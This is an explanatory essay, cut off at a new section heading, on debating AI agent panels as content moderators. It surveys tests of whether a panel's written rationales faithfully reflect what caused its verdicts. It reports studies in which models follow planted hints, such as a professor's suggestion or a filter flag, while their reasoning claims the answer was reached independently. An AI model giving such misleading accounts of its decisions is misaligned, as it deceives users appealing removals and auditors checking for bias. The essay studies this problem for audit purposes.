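# Debating AI agents as content moderators: are their explanations faithful, and do they make decisions more trustworthy?

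## Moderation by discussing agents, and what a faithful explanation is

Content moderation means checking what people post online against the law and a platform's own rules, and acting on posts that break them. The decision is usually whether to leave a post up or take it down, though platforms also hide posts or limit how far they spread. Automated systems already make many of these decisions. Some researchers now propose giving the difficult ones to a group of AI language models that discuss the post before one of them decides or they vote. The discussion then also serves as the explanation. However, a text can give good reasons for a decision that was reached in some other way, so the discussion may not really explain the decision.

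Such groups suit only some posts. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, that running a large model on every post is too slow and expensive. Large models therefore typically handle the sarcasm, cultural allusion and complicated harassment that smaller classifiers miss. People disagree about these posts too. In research the survey reviews, human annotators reached only moderate agreement on whether implicitly toxic statements were harmful.

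### Who reads the explanation

A user whose post is removed wants to know which words led to the removal, under which rule, and how to appeal. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act obliges hosting services to give users clear and specific reasons whenever they remove or restrict content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its database of moderation decisions. Under *Article 17* of the Act, those reasons must include, among other things, any use of automated means in taking the decision, the legal or contractual ground, why that ground applies, and the possibilities for redress. In a complaint about YouTube, the German civil-rights organisation GFF reads the article strictly, as requiring the platform to identify the disputed part of the content and give the facts behind the decision. That is a litigant's reading, but a user who lacks those details will struggle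 to write a useful appeal.

A human moderator reviewing the case has a different job, which is to reach a sound decision of their own quickly. Seeing the relevant policy clause beside the passage in question helps with that. Kath and colleagues describe a tool in which language models gave inconsistent final verdicts but were good at picking out problematic passages and defining key terms. A moderator can therefore find an explanation useful even when they overturn the verdict.

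Auditors have the most to lose when a model's rationale (the natural-language reasons it gives for a decision) doesn't match what caused the decision. They examine decisions in bulk to find out whether a system treats different groups alike and whether its standards drift over time. The Act requires online platforms to send their statements of reasons to the Commission's public database, which auditors can use for this work. But if removals depended on the author's dialect while every rationale cited the hate-speech clause, a database of those rationales would hide the pattern.

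### Agents, panels and transcripts

In this literature, an agent is a system built on a language model that can reason, plan, remember and use tools in pursuit of a goal. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, uses roughly this definition. In a debate, an agent is often just a model plus a prompt that assigns it a role. In 81.5 percent of the 151 designs in the review, all the agents in a debate ran on the same underlying model, so three agents that disagree may well be one model given three sets of instructions.

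Here, a panel is a group of agents that exchange messages about one post before a decision, and a transcript is the record of those messages. *Meta-Moderator* (2026), a paper on training the component that ends a debate, describes how the exchange works. Given an input $x$, each agent $i$ first writes a response $r_i^0$ on its own. In later rounds, it reads the other agents' responses and updates its own. The transcript $H_t$ contains everything through round $t$. A separate decision layer then produces the verdict, either by counting the agents' final labels or by giving $H_t$ to a judge model. Motger and colleagues found that the group decided collectively in 52.3 percent of designs and a judge decided in 39.1 percent.

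Designs also differ in how the agents talk. In adversarial debate, the prompt assigns the agents opposing positions. *Fact or Fake?* (2026), a system for checking claims, pairs a sceptic that tries to falsify the claim with a supporter that tries to verify it. A neutral judge model then reads the full transcript and summaries of the evidence. The moderation version has a prosecutor, a defender and a judge. Assigning positions guarantees counterarguments, but Motger and colleagues note that it can also impose a conflict the task does not call for.

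In consultation, one agent stays in charge. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system in which a moderator agent rates the post first. Only if the moderator is unsure does the system bring in an agent representing the targeted group, with background drawn from Wikipedia. The exchange is one question and one answer, which is hardly a debate (Motger and colleagues exclude one-directional feedback from their definition), but it still leaves a transcript.

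In a round-table discussion, no agent is in charge. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) built *ReConcile* this way, using three models from different companies. Each model first answers alone. In up to three rounds of discussion, it then sees every agent's answer, explanation and stated confidence, and revises its own. A confidence-weighted vote decides the team's answer. They tested it on mathematics, logic and common-sense questions with known right answers, which moderation cases do not always have.

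### An ambiguous post

In an invented example, a user posts, "Great, another family of them moved in. There goes the street." The platform's policy forbids demeaning people for their ethnicity or religion. Nothing in the post identifies "them", but an automatic filter has flagged it as possibly hostile to immigrants and passed it to a panel of three.

The moderator agent starts out unsure. An agent speaking for the targeted group writes that residents have long used lines like this one against minority families moving in. An agent defending the author replies that "them" could be anybody, weekend renters or for that matter foxes, and that grumbling about neighbours breaks no rule. After a second round the moderator agent issues the verdict "remove", with this rationale:

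> "Another family of them" reduces the new neighbours to members of a group, and "there goes the street" presents their arrival as harmful to the street. The policy forbids demeaning people for their ethnicity or religion.

A moderation decision and its rationale can be judged on four properties that vary independently. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the verdict. Its plausibility is how convincing readers find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language-processing software, after finding that many researchers measured plausibility and faithfulness as if they were the same. A rationale is grounded in evidence if the post, the policy or the supplied documents support its claims. A verdict is correct if the policy, properly applied to the facts, calls for that outcome.

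| What happened | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The moderator agent took "them" for an ethnic group and removed the post for that reason. The author meant foxes. | Faithfulness | Correctness |
| The filter's flag settled the matter, and the moderator agent would have removed any flagged post. The rationale quotes the post and the policy accurately and persuades its readers. | Plausibility, evidence grounding | Faithfulness |
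| The agent speaking for the group misquoted the post as "another dirty family". The moderator agent relied on the misquotation, and the rationale repeats it. | Faithfulness | Evidence grounding |
| The author's replies make a racist meaning plain, so removal was right. The rationale reads only "This post is inappropriate. It breaks our policy." | Correctness | Plausibility |

The case of the filter's flag is the troublesome one, because careful reading will not expose it. A moderator can compare the rationale with the post and the policy, and may later learn what the author meant, but cannot see the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against human-labelled right answers, since a wrong decision can have a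 faithful explanation.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation looks suspicious, but none of the highlights reflect what the model did. A transcript that helped moderators catch bad verdicts could be unfaithful in the same way.

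An explanation's plausibility depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe that a specialist may see through a technical explanation that impresses a layperson, and that hate speech annotators give different labels and explanations depending on their backgrounds and values. The person who wrote the invented post and the family next door could form opposite views of the same two sentences, but how faithful the sentences are would not change.

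Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that when developers call a model "inherently interpretable", meaning that its workings are open to view by construction, the claim still has to be verified. Researchers had said this of attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the words of an input, until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about other models, but their warning also applies to panels of agents, because a discussion in plain English can look transparent without being a faithful record of how the panel reached its decision.

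### Faithfulness in degrees

An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information and will diverge from that process for some inputs. Almost any method of explanation will therefore fail a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness once someone finds a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this standard unproductive and asked for a graded one, under which an explanation might be faithful enough for some models, tasks or kinds of input and not for others. For example, a panel's rationales might be dependable on posts with open slurs but not on sarcasm about a street.

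Later measurements are consistent with faithfulness being a matter of degree. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict the explaining models' behaviour. For the best performers, adding the explanation corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without it. The explanations therefore carried information about the models' criteria, but about two thirds of the errors remained.

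Judging whether an explanation is faithful requires some idea of what it means for two pieces of reasoning to match. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing work rested on three mostly unstated assumptions: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way, that one model decides similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar, and that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models fit all three badly. The same model can answer the same input differently on two runs, and deleting a comma can flip the output. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after someone has removed every word that expressed it. A panel's discussion combines many such outputs, so a small chance difference in the first round could plausibly grow by the last. As *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*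 (2024) notes, no one has the true explanation to compare against, and the size and secrecy of commercial models rule out most direct inspection, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as changing the input and seeing how the output changes.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Platforms may hope that explanations will make people trust moderation more, which is only good if the system deserves that trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as an attitude in which a person perceives a system as able to keep some "contract", an expectation about how it will behave, and accepts the risk that it won't. A system is trustworthy if it can in fact keep the contract. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by degrading the system and seeing whether trust falls.

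To test whether human reviewers' trust in the panel is warranted, one could replace the model behind the moderator agent with a worse one that writes equally fluent messages but gets half of the ambiguous posts wrong. If reviewers kept accepting verdicts at the same rate, their trust must have been based on something other than the panel's accuracy, perhaps the fluency of the messages or the sight of agents disagreeing. That trust would have been unwarranted even before the swap, when the panel was good.

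The contract must also be explicit. A panel might be trusted to remove only posts that break the policy, to treat posts about every group alike, or to give the reasons that decided the case. It could break the third contract while keeping the other two.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from a system's behaviour, such as a record of correct decisions on representative cases. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding the system's true reasoning and finding that it matches one's idea of how such decisions should be made. A panel with an excellent record could earn extrinsic trust even if its transcript played no part in its decisions. But if people trust the panel because of its transcript, the transcript has to be faithful for that trust to be warranted. An explanation also succeeds when it leads people to distrust a bad panel.

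### What there is to be faithful to

With a panel, "what produced the decision" covers several computations, and an explanation can match one of them and miss another.

Each agent also gives its own answer. The agent defending the author finished on "keep" and cited the vagueness of "them". That vagueness may have produced the answer, but the agent's role more likely did, since the prompt told it to defend the author and it would have defended a clearer post on other grounds. An advocate's argument can be well grounded and worth reading even if it doesn't report why the agent answered as it did.

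It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether one agent influenced another. The moderator agent went from "unsure" to "remove" after the message about how residents have used such lines. That message may have changed its decision, but the agent might also have arrived at "remove" on a second pass with nothing new to read, or reacted to the fact that there was an objection and not to its content. Motger and colleagues found that agents exchange natural language in 99.3 percent of designs and pass messages on unaltered in 86.1 percent, so a transcript can usually hold everything that went between them, but it doesn't show which parts had any effect.

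Last comes the step that turns the discussion into a verdict. Under a majority vote, only the labels count at this point, and the arguments matter just insofar as they changed somebody's label. *ReConcile* uses a formula:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is agent $i$'s answer, $p_i$ is its stated confidence, and $f$ is a function that recalibrates the confidence; the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the agent's answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose two agents answer "keep" with recalibrated weights of 0.3 each and one answers "remove" with 0.8. The system removes the post, by 0.8 to 0.6, even though most of the agents answered "keep". A faithful explanation of that decision has to include the weights, however good the arguments were. When a judge model decides instead, text is an input to the decision, but it may not be the text the public sees,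 because in some designs the judge reads only a summary written by another agent.

The explanation for a panel's decision can also be unfaithful even when each agent's rationale is faithful. For example, two of the three agents might vote to remove the post for different reasons. One reads it as an ethnic slur, while the other thinks it exposes an identifiable family to harassment and does not find it racist. Each agent's rationale could be faithful, but if the platform then sends the author the two sentences about ethnicity and religion, it gives a reason that only one of the three agents held.

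## How the faithfulness of a written rationale is tested

To test a rationale, researchers change one thing, run the model again and check whether the rationale fits what happened to the decision. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) distinguish two properties that such tests measure. A rationale has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decides. It has causal faithfulness if the decision also depends on the reasoning text. A rationale written after the decision can't have causal faithfulness, but it can still accurately describe how the model decided.

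### Changing the post

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the counterfactual test for written explanations. They insert a few words $W$ into an input $x$ to make a new input $x'$, and the model answers and explains again. If the answer changes, at least one of the inserted words should turn up in the new explanation $e'$:

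$$f(x') \neq f(x)\ \text{ and }\ W \cap e' = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; e' \text{ is unfaithful}$$

In one example, a model reads about a man in a black suit, judges whether "A tall person in a suit" follows, and answers "neutral". When the suit becomes a blue suit, the answer changes to "contradiction", but the explanation is about whether the man is tall.

In an invented moderation example, a tester collects 100 posts such as "Great, another Polish family moved in. There goes the street," and swaps only the word that names the group, so that "Polish" becomes "Somali". The panel's verdict flips on 20 posts, and the new rationale mentions the swapped word in 8 of them. In the terms Atanasova and colleagues use, the edit changed the verdict on 20 percent of posts, the rationale omitted the word in 60 percent of the flips, and 12 percent of all posts had both a flip and an omission.

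In the other 8 of the 20 cases (40 percent) where changing the identity word changed the verdict, the rationale mentioned the word. This doesn't mean that 40 percent of the panel's rationales are faithful, because the test doesn't measure faithfulness for the 80 posts whose verdicts stayed the same, or detect any cause other than the identity word. A rationale can also mention the word without disclosing that it changed the verdict. Someone who read "The post presents a Somali family as harmful to the street" couldn't tell that the same post about a Polish family stayed up.

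Some of the 20 flips may also be noise. If the panel's decision changes on 5 of the 100 posts when the tester reruns them unchanged, then perhaps a quarter of the flips were not caused by the swapped word, and a rationale that omits the word in those cases leaves out nothing that affected the decision. Because 20 flips is also a small sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around 8 out of 20 runs from about 22 to 61 percent.

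The share of all inputs found to have an unmentioned cause depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. Atanasova and colleagues tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as text from a model trained to change the answer. When they tested one explaining model on a set of common-sense questions, the random words exposed unfaithful explanations on 42 percent of inputs, the trained model's insertions on 46 percent, and the two methods together on 59 percent. They warn against reading such figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, and acknowledge that an insertion might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the explaining model's attention to another part of the input.

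In their other test, Atanasova and colleagues build a new input from the reasons the model gave and check whether it still gives the same answer. If those reasons really produced the answer, they should be enough to produce it again. For the invented post from the previous section, the tester would submit only what the rationale relies on, something like "they are all the same, and they ruin the street", and see whether the panel still removes it. This test is hard to automate. On e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, they could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs.

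### Mentions that carry no information

Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Every inserted word then appears in the explanation, whether or not it affected the model's decision. This could inflate the scores of moderation rationales, because a good rationale quotes the post.

Siegel and colleagues therefore look at whether explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. They also replace the yes-or-no question of whether the answer flipped with a measure of how far the model's probabilities moved, the total variation distance:

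$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}|P(y)-Q(y)|$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities the model gives to each answer $y$ before and after the edit. With two verdicts, the distance is the size of the change in the probability of "remove". An edit that raises this probability from 49 to 51 percent flips the verdict but has a distance of only 0.02, while one that raises it from 1 to 49 percent has a distance of 0.48 without flipping the verdict. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across many edits, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the edit. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score of 0 means that the edits mentioned in explanations are, on average, no more influential than those left out.

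The two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations on the common-sense dataset ECQA scored best on the original test, with 24 percent of influential insertions unmentioned, compared with 29 percent on e-SNLI. They scored worst on the correlation, at 0.08 compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. Explanations on ECQA were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned nearly everything.

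Many panels produce only a verdict, with no probabilities to compare. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* has a version for that situation: *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) correlates two yes-or-no facts, whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions the edit, and this simpler score predicts most of the variation in the original one. With counts, the correlation is

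$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the flipped verdicts with and without a mention, and $c$ and $d$ are the unflipped ones with and without. In the invented test, $a=8$ and $b=12$. If 32 of the 80 unflipped posts also have rationales that name the group, then $\phi=0$, and the panel names groups 40 percent of the time whatever happens. If only 4 of the 80 do, $\phi$ is about 0.43. So an auditor who hears "40 percent" should ask how often the rationale mentions the word when it made no difference.

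### Planting a hint

A tester can also add something that should have no bearing on the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions with and without such hints. The hints included a suggested answer, a reminder of an earlier answer and information about how a grader would score the response. Young then took the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer and counted how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The score excludes cases where a model ignored the hint, since there was no influence to report.

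Panels often receive a hint before they discuss a post, such as a flag from an automatic filter. A tester can run the same panel with and without the flag. If the verdict is "keep" without the flag and "remove" with it, but the rationale covers only the post's wording, the rationale omits something that changed the decision.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not detect the biasing feature, in which case it can't be expected to mention that feature. This is a fair point about what we can demand of a model, but a rationale that omits the flag is just as misleading to a user trying to appeal, whether or not the model could have mentioned it.

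Passing a hint test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model that acknowledges an obvious planted remark may still leave out subtler influences that testers didn't think to plant.

### Cutting or damaging the reasoning

If a model writes a chain of thought (reasoning text that comes before its answer), testers can alter that text directly. Lanham and colleagues (2023) devised four ways to do this, which Parcalabescu and Frank later reran on other models.

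| Change to the reasoning | Result that counts against faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Cut it short and force an early answer | The answer stays the same |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Replace the text with dots | The answer stays the same |

Lanham and colleagues condense the forced early answers into one number, the area over the curve. Let $m(s)$ be the share of cases in which the answer forced after a fraction $s$ of the reasoning matches the answer after all of it. Then

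$$\mathrm{AOC} = 1-\int_0^1 m(s)\,ds$$

In an invented example, a judge model's early verdicts match its final ones in 70 percent of cases with no reasoning, 80 percent after a quarter of it, 90 percent after half, and 100 percent from three quarters on. If these points are joined with straight lines, the area between the lines and 100 percent is about 0.11, so most verdicts were settled before the judge had written much. With only two possible verdicts, random early guesses would match half the time, so the score would rarely be far above 0.5 even if the verdict depended entirely on the reasoning. Scores from moderation therefore aren't directly comparable with scores from four-option questions.

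*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) uses only the start of this curve. The model answers a mathematics problem with and without reasoning, and the reasoning counts as faithful if the two answers differ. Mehta notes that this tests whether the reasoning was necessary, and that asking for an answer alone may change how the model processes the question. A model that can solve the problem with or without written reasoning scores zero, even when the reasoning it wrote is exactly how it solved the problem.

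The score can also be unstable. In Mehta's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.270 to 0.891 when the number of reasoning attempts per problem went from one to five. Mehta scored each attempt separately, so extra attempts should not by themselves change the proportion that pass. Such a large jump looks more like a measurement problem than an improvement in reasoning.

Deleting smaller pieces of a model's reasoning can fail to detect steps it used if those steps are redundant. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) delete one sentence at a time. Necessity is how often a deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is how often one sentence on its own recovers it. They multiply necessity by one minus sufficiency, so a high score means that the sentences work only together. For the invented post, suppose a model reasons that "them" singles out a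 group and, separately, that "there goes the street" presents the group as a harm. If either point is enough to remove the post, deleting one doesn't change the verdict, and the reasoning scores zero even if the model used both.

In Basu and Chakraborty's results, Kimi-K2.5 got 2 percent of grade-school mathematics answers right without reasoning and 96 percent with it, yet deleting a single sentence of the reasoning changed the answer only about 1 percent of the time. A test that replaces all of the reasoning and one that removes a sentence at a time would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether this model uses its reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty interpret this as "scaffolding", in which the model needs the steps as a whole but no particular step.

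Testers can also rewrite the reasoning so that it supports a different answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) prompts a model to edit an explanation as little as possible so that it supports another answer, and then to answer again from the edited text. In a moderation judge's reasoning, a tester might change "presents their arrival as harmful" to "jokes about the parking" and see whether the decision changes from "remove" to "keep". If it does, the judge responds to the content of the reasoning, at least when it has to decide from that reasoning.

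### Predicting other verdicts

A rationale that reflects how a panel decides should help someone predict what the panel will do with similar posts, a property researchers call simulatability. In the invented case, the panel's stated objection is that "another family of them" reduces people to members of a group. A reader would expect the panel to remove "Great, another family of Bulgarians moved in. There goes the street" and to keep "Great, another family of foxes moved in. There goes the street." If the panel removes both, the stated reason was at most part of its actual criterion.

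Some verdicts are easy to guess without any rationale, so testers compare readers' accuracy with the rationale, $p_1$, to their accuracy without it, $p_0$:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If readers correctly predict 70 of 100 verdicts from the posts alone and 79 with the rationales, the rationales have removed 9 of the 30 errors, or 30 percent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports an improvement of roughly one-third on this kind of measure. The measure gives partial credit, which suits faithfulness because a rationale can be more or less faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about verbal descriptions of a model's internal states, likewise proposes crediting a description in proportion to the correct counterfactual predictions it yields.

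The related posts have to raise the issue the rationale addresses, because even a faithful rationale about ethnic slurs won't help anyone predict a verdict on spam. Readers can also predict correctly because they share the panel's sense of what is offensive, so the test needs predictions made without the rationale for comparison.

### Looking past the text

Two further methods depend less on wording and need access to the model itself. Parcalabescu and Frank compare which input words contributed to the answer with which contributed to the explanation. They estimate each word's contribution with a Shapley value, the average change in the probability of the model's output when that word is revealed, taken over many combinations of the other words. They then scale the values for each output so that their absolute sizes add up to 1:

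$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i|\phi_i|},\qquad \text{CC-SHAP}=\cos(c^{P},c^{E})$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value of word $j$, $c^{P}$ lists the scaled contributions to the prediction, and $c^{E}$ lists the contributions to the explanation, averaged over the words the model generates. The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they are orthogonal.

Suppose the verdict on the invented post depends 10 percent on "another family of them", 10 percent on "moved in" and 80 percent on "there goes the street", while the rationale depends on them 80, 10 and 10 percent. The score is about 0.26, which suggests that the rationale relies mostly on words that had little effect on the verdict. Computing the score doesn't require anyone to edit the post or judge whether a rationale mentions something. On e-SNLI, average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged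 from −0.11 to 0.18 across eleven models, so the answers and explanations used the input in largely unrelated ways.

Parcalabescu and Frank regard similar contributions as necessary for faithfulness but not as proof of it. In moderation, they may not even be necessary, because a rationale that quotes the post has to draw on the quoted words to copy them, whatever the verdict drew on. The method also takes about four minutes per example and needs the model's probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold.

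Tutek and colleagues (2025) change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to make it unlearn the content of one reasoning step, and then check whether its answer changes. Deleting a sentence from the chain of thought doesn't remove the underlying knowledge, so the model can often supply the missing step without writing it. If the answer changes after unlearning, the model was relying on the step's content, even if it didn't need the written sentence. If the answer stays the same, the step may have played no part in it, or the unlearning may have failed. The tester also has to check that the unlearning didn't damage the model more generally, because a damaged model will change its answers for other reasons. Basu and Chakraborty count this among the methods that can't be used on closed commercial models, since it requires access to their weights.

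### Extending the tests to a panel

These methods were all built for one model and one text, but a panel has several of each. Tests based on mentions are also too easy to pass with a panel's transcript, because three agents quoting a post at one another over two rounds will name the swapped identity word somewhere, much as the long explanations on ECQA did. A tester should decide in advance whether to check each agent's messages, the whole transcript or only the rationale that the user receives, and should also count mentions on posts where the swap didn't change the verdict.

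Forcing early answers is easy to adapt to debates. The tester asks each agent for a label before it has read any messages and again after every round, and asks the judge for a verdict after it has read none, some and all of the transcript. The resulting curve has rounds of discussion on the horizontal axis, where Lanham and colleagues have fractions of a chain of thought. The tester should ask these questions in copies of the conversation, because an agent that has already answered "keep" may stick to it.

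A message intervention alters or removes what one agent tells another and leaves everything else as it was. In the invented discussion, the tester could delete the message about how residents have used such lines, reword it, replace the argument but keep its conclusion, or keep the argument and reverse its conclusion. If the moderator agent follows the conclusion whatever the argument, the argument in the transcript didn't persuade it of anything. For a single message, the effect on the verdict is

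$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{remove}\mid\text{message}) - \Pr(\text{remove}\mid\text{message withheld})$$

which the tester estimates over repeated runs, since one run may come out either way by chance.

To separate the effect of the messages from the effect of reconsidering, the tester can run a reflection control, in which the agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's messages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the moderator agent ends on "remove" in 18 of 20 runs with discussion and in 15 of 20 with reflection alone. The discussion then accounts for a difference of 3 runs in 20, although all 18 transcripts look like cases of persuasion. Redundancy is as much of a problem here as in a chain of thought, because if two agents make the same argument, deleting one message changes nothing. The tester has to remove both.

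The last step is easy to test when a vote or a formula produces the verdict. Anyone with the labels and weights can change one label at a time, recompute the verdict exactly, and see which agent was decisive.

### How far the tests disagree

If these methods all measured the same property well, their results should roughly agree. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and their own measure on the same eleven models, using 100 examples from each task. For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of e-SNLI examples that counted as faithful under each of six tests.

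| Test | LLaMA 2-7b | LLaMA 2-7b-chat | GPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Planted hints | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Forced early answer | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Dots in place of reasoning | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Inserted mistakes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Reworded reasoning | 47 | 71 | 100 |

LLaMA 2-7b scores 1 percent or 65 percent for faithfulness, depending on the test. Its chat version scores higher on the hint and rewording tests but lower on the other four. GPT2, an old and weak model, scores mostly 0 or 100 percent because it tends to give the same answer however the text is changed. An unchanged answer counts as faithful when the tester plants a hint, but as unfaithful when the tester inserts a mistake.

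Some disagreement between the tests is expected, because the counterfactual edits apply to explanations written after the answer and the other five tests apply to reasoning written before it. The models are also several years old, and 100 examples per task is few. But the disagreements are far too large to be sampling error. A result such as "the panel's rationales are 65 percent faithful" therefore means little unless the audit names the test it used.

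### What counts as mentioning the hint

Two auditors can get different results from the same hint test on the same outputs because they must judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran different automatic classifiers on the 10,276 influenced cases. One searched for phrases that signal acknowledgment and passed the cases it missed to three language models, which voted. This method classified 82.6 percent of the cases as faithful. Another classifier, the single model Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer and classified 69.7 percent as faithful.

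The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, such as a professor's opinion, where the rates were 97.3 and 53.9 percent. The classifiers' agreement on these cases was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only the phrase-and-vote classifier labeled the rationale "faithful" in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in 2. The models' ranking also depended on the classifier. Switching from one to the other moved Qwen3.5-27B from first of twelve to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third.

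A typical disputed answer notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as acknowledging the hint, while Sonnet classifies it as a claim to have reached B independently. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them. Sonnet's stricter reading seems better for judging faithfulness as defined here, because Young selected cases in which the model had switched to B when the hint was present. An explanation that presents the professor's opinion as incidental therefore misreports how the model reached B. The mention still has some value, because it at least lets a reviewer see that the hint was present.

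The same choice would affect the result of the invented swap test. A word search finds the group named in 8 out of 20 rationales. A classifier that counts only rationales that cite the group's identity as a factor in the decision might find one or none.

### Consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank raise the more basic objection that nearly all of these tests measure self-consistency, because they compare outputs with other outputs. A model might produce its answers by one internal process and its explanations by another, and the two could still agree on every input tested. They argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but cannot establish it without examining the model's internals, and even then it is unclear how much the two processes would have to share. They apply the objection to their own measure too, and claim only that it gets closer to the internals than tests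 on outputs do.

Failing a test may be stronger evidence that a rationale is unfaithful than passing is that it is faithful. If swapping "Polish" for "Somali" in a post flips the verdict, but the rationale cites the phrase "there goes the street", which is in both versions, the rationale is at best incomplete. A pass shows only that this test found no conflict.

How damaging the objection is depends on what a faithful rationale has to match. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, treats faithful self-description as one kind of self-consistency, in which what a model says about its behaviour agrees with how it behaves on the relevant inputs. An auditor can use this definition to check whether a panel treats posts about different groups alike. A rationale that correctly predicts the panel's verdicts across thousands of varied posts is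 useful for the audit even if the model produced it by a different process from the one that produced the verdicts. However, the two processes could diverge without warning on inputs that nobody tested.

### Testing the tests

A test of faithfulness would be easy to evaluate against a set of rationales already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a set in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collecting over 1,000 chains of thought from four models on logic, factual, mathematical and biological questions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, looking for signs such as skipped steps or reasoning that seemed to justify an answer chosen beforehand. They discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

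Shen and colleagues then scored eleven detection methods, including random guessing, against those labels. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flagged, and has a maximum of 100. On logic questions answered by LLaMA 3.1, random guessing scored 35.4, forcing early answers 48.6 and inserting mistakes 47.9. A language model that judged the whole chain scored 77.7. On mathematics questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, forcing early answers scored 10.7 and guessing 10.1. Judge models usually did best, but on biology questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing steps scored 66.7 and the judge 42.5.

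The judges' lead is hard to interpret because the experts had no access to the models' computations either. The experts labelled chains of thought by reading them, which gives a language model that also reads them an obvious advantage in reproducing the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking applies to these experts too. They could label a smooth chain "faithful" even though it hid the influence of a planted hint, and a test that exposed that influence by forcing an early answer would then lose points. The benchmark does show how poorly interventions on the reasoning match expert readers' labels, which matters if reviewers are going to rely on either.

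Unlike a single model, a panel of agents can be used to check whether a faithfulness test works, because the panel's last step can be replaced. A tester could let the agents discuss posts as usual and have one of them write the rationale, but use a short program to set every verdict from the filter's flag, ignoring the discussion. The tester would then know what caused each verdict, and any test that scored those rationales as faithful would have failed.

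## The view that dialogue opens the decision to inspection

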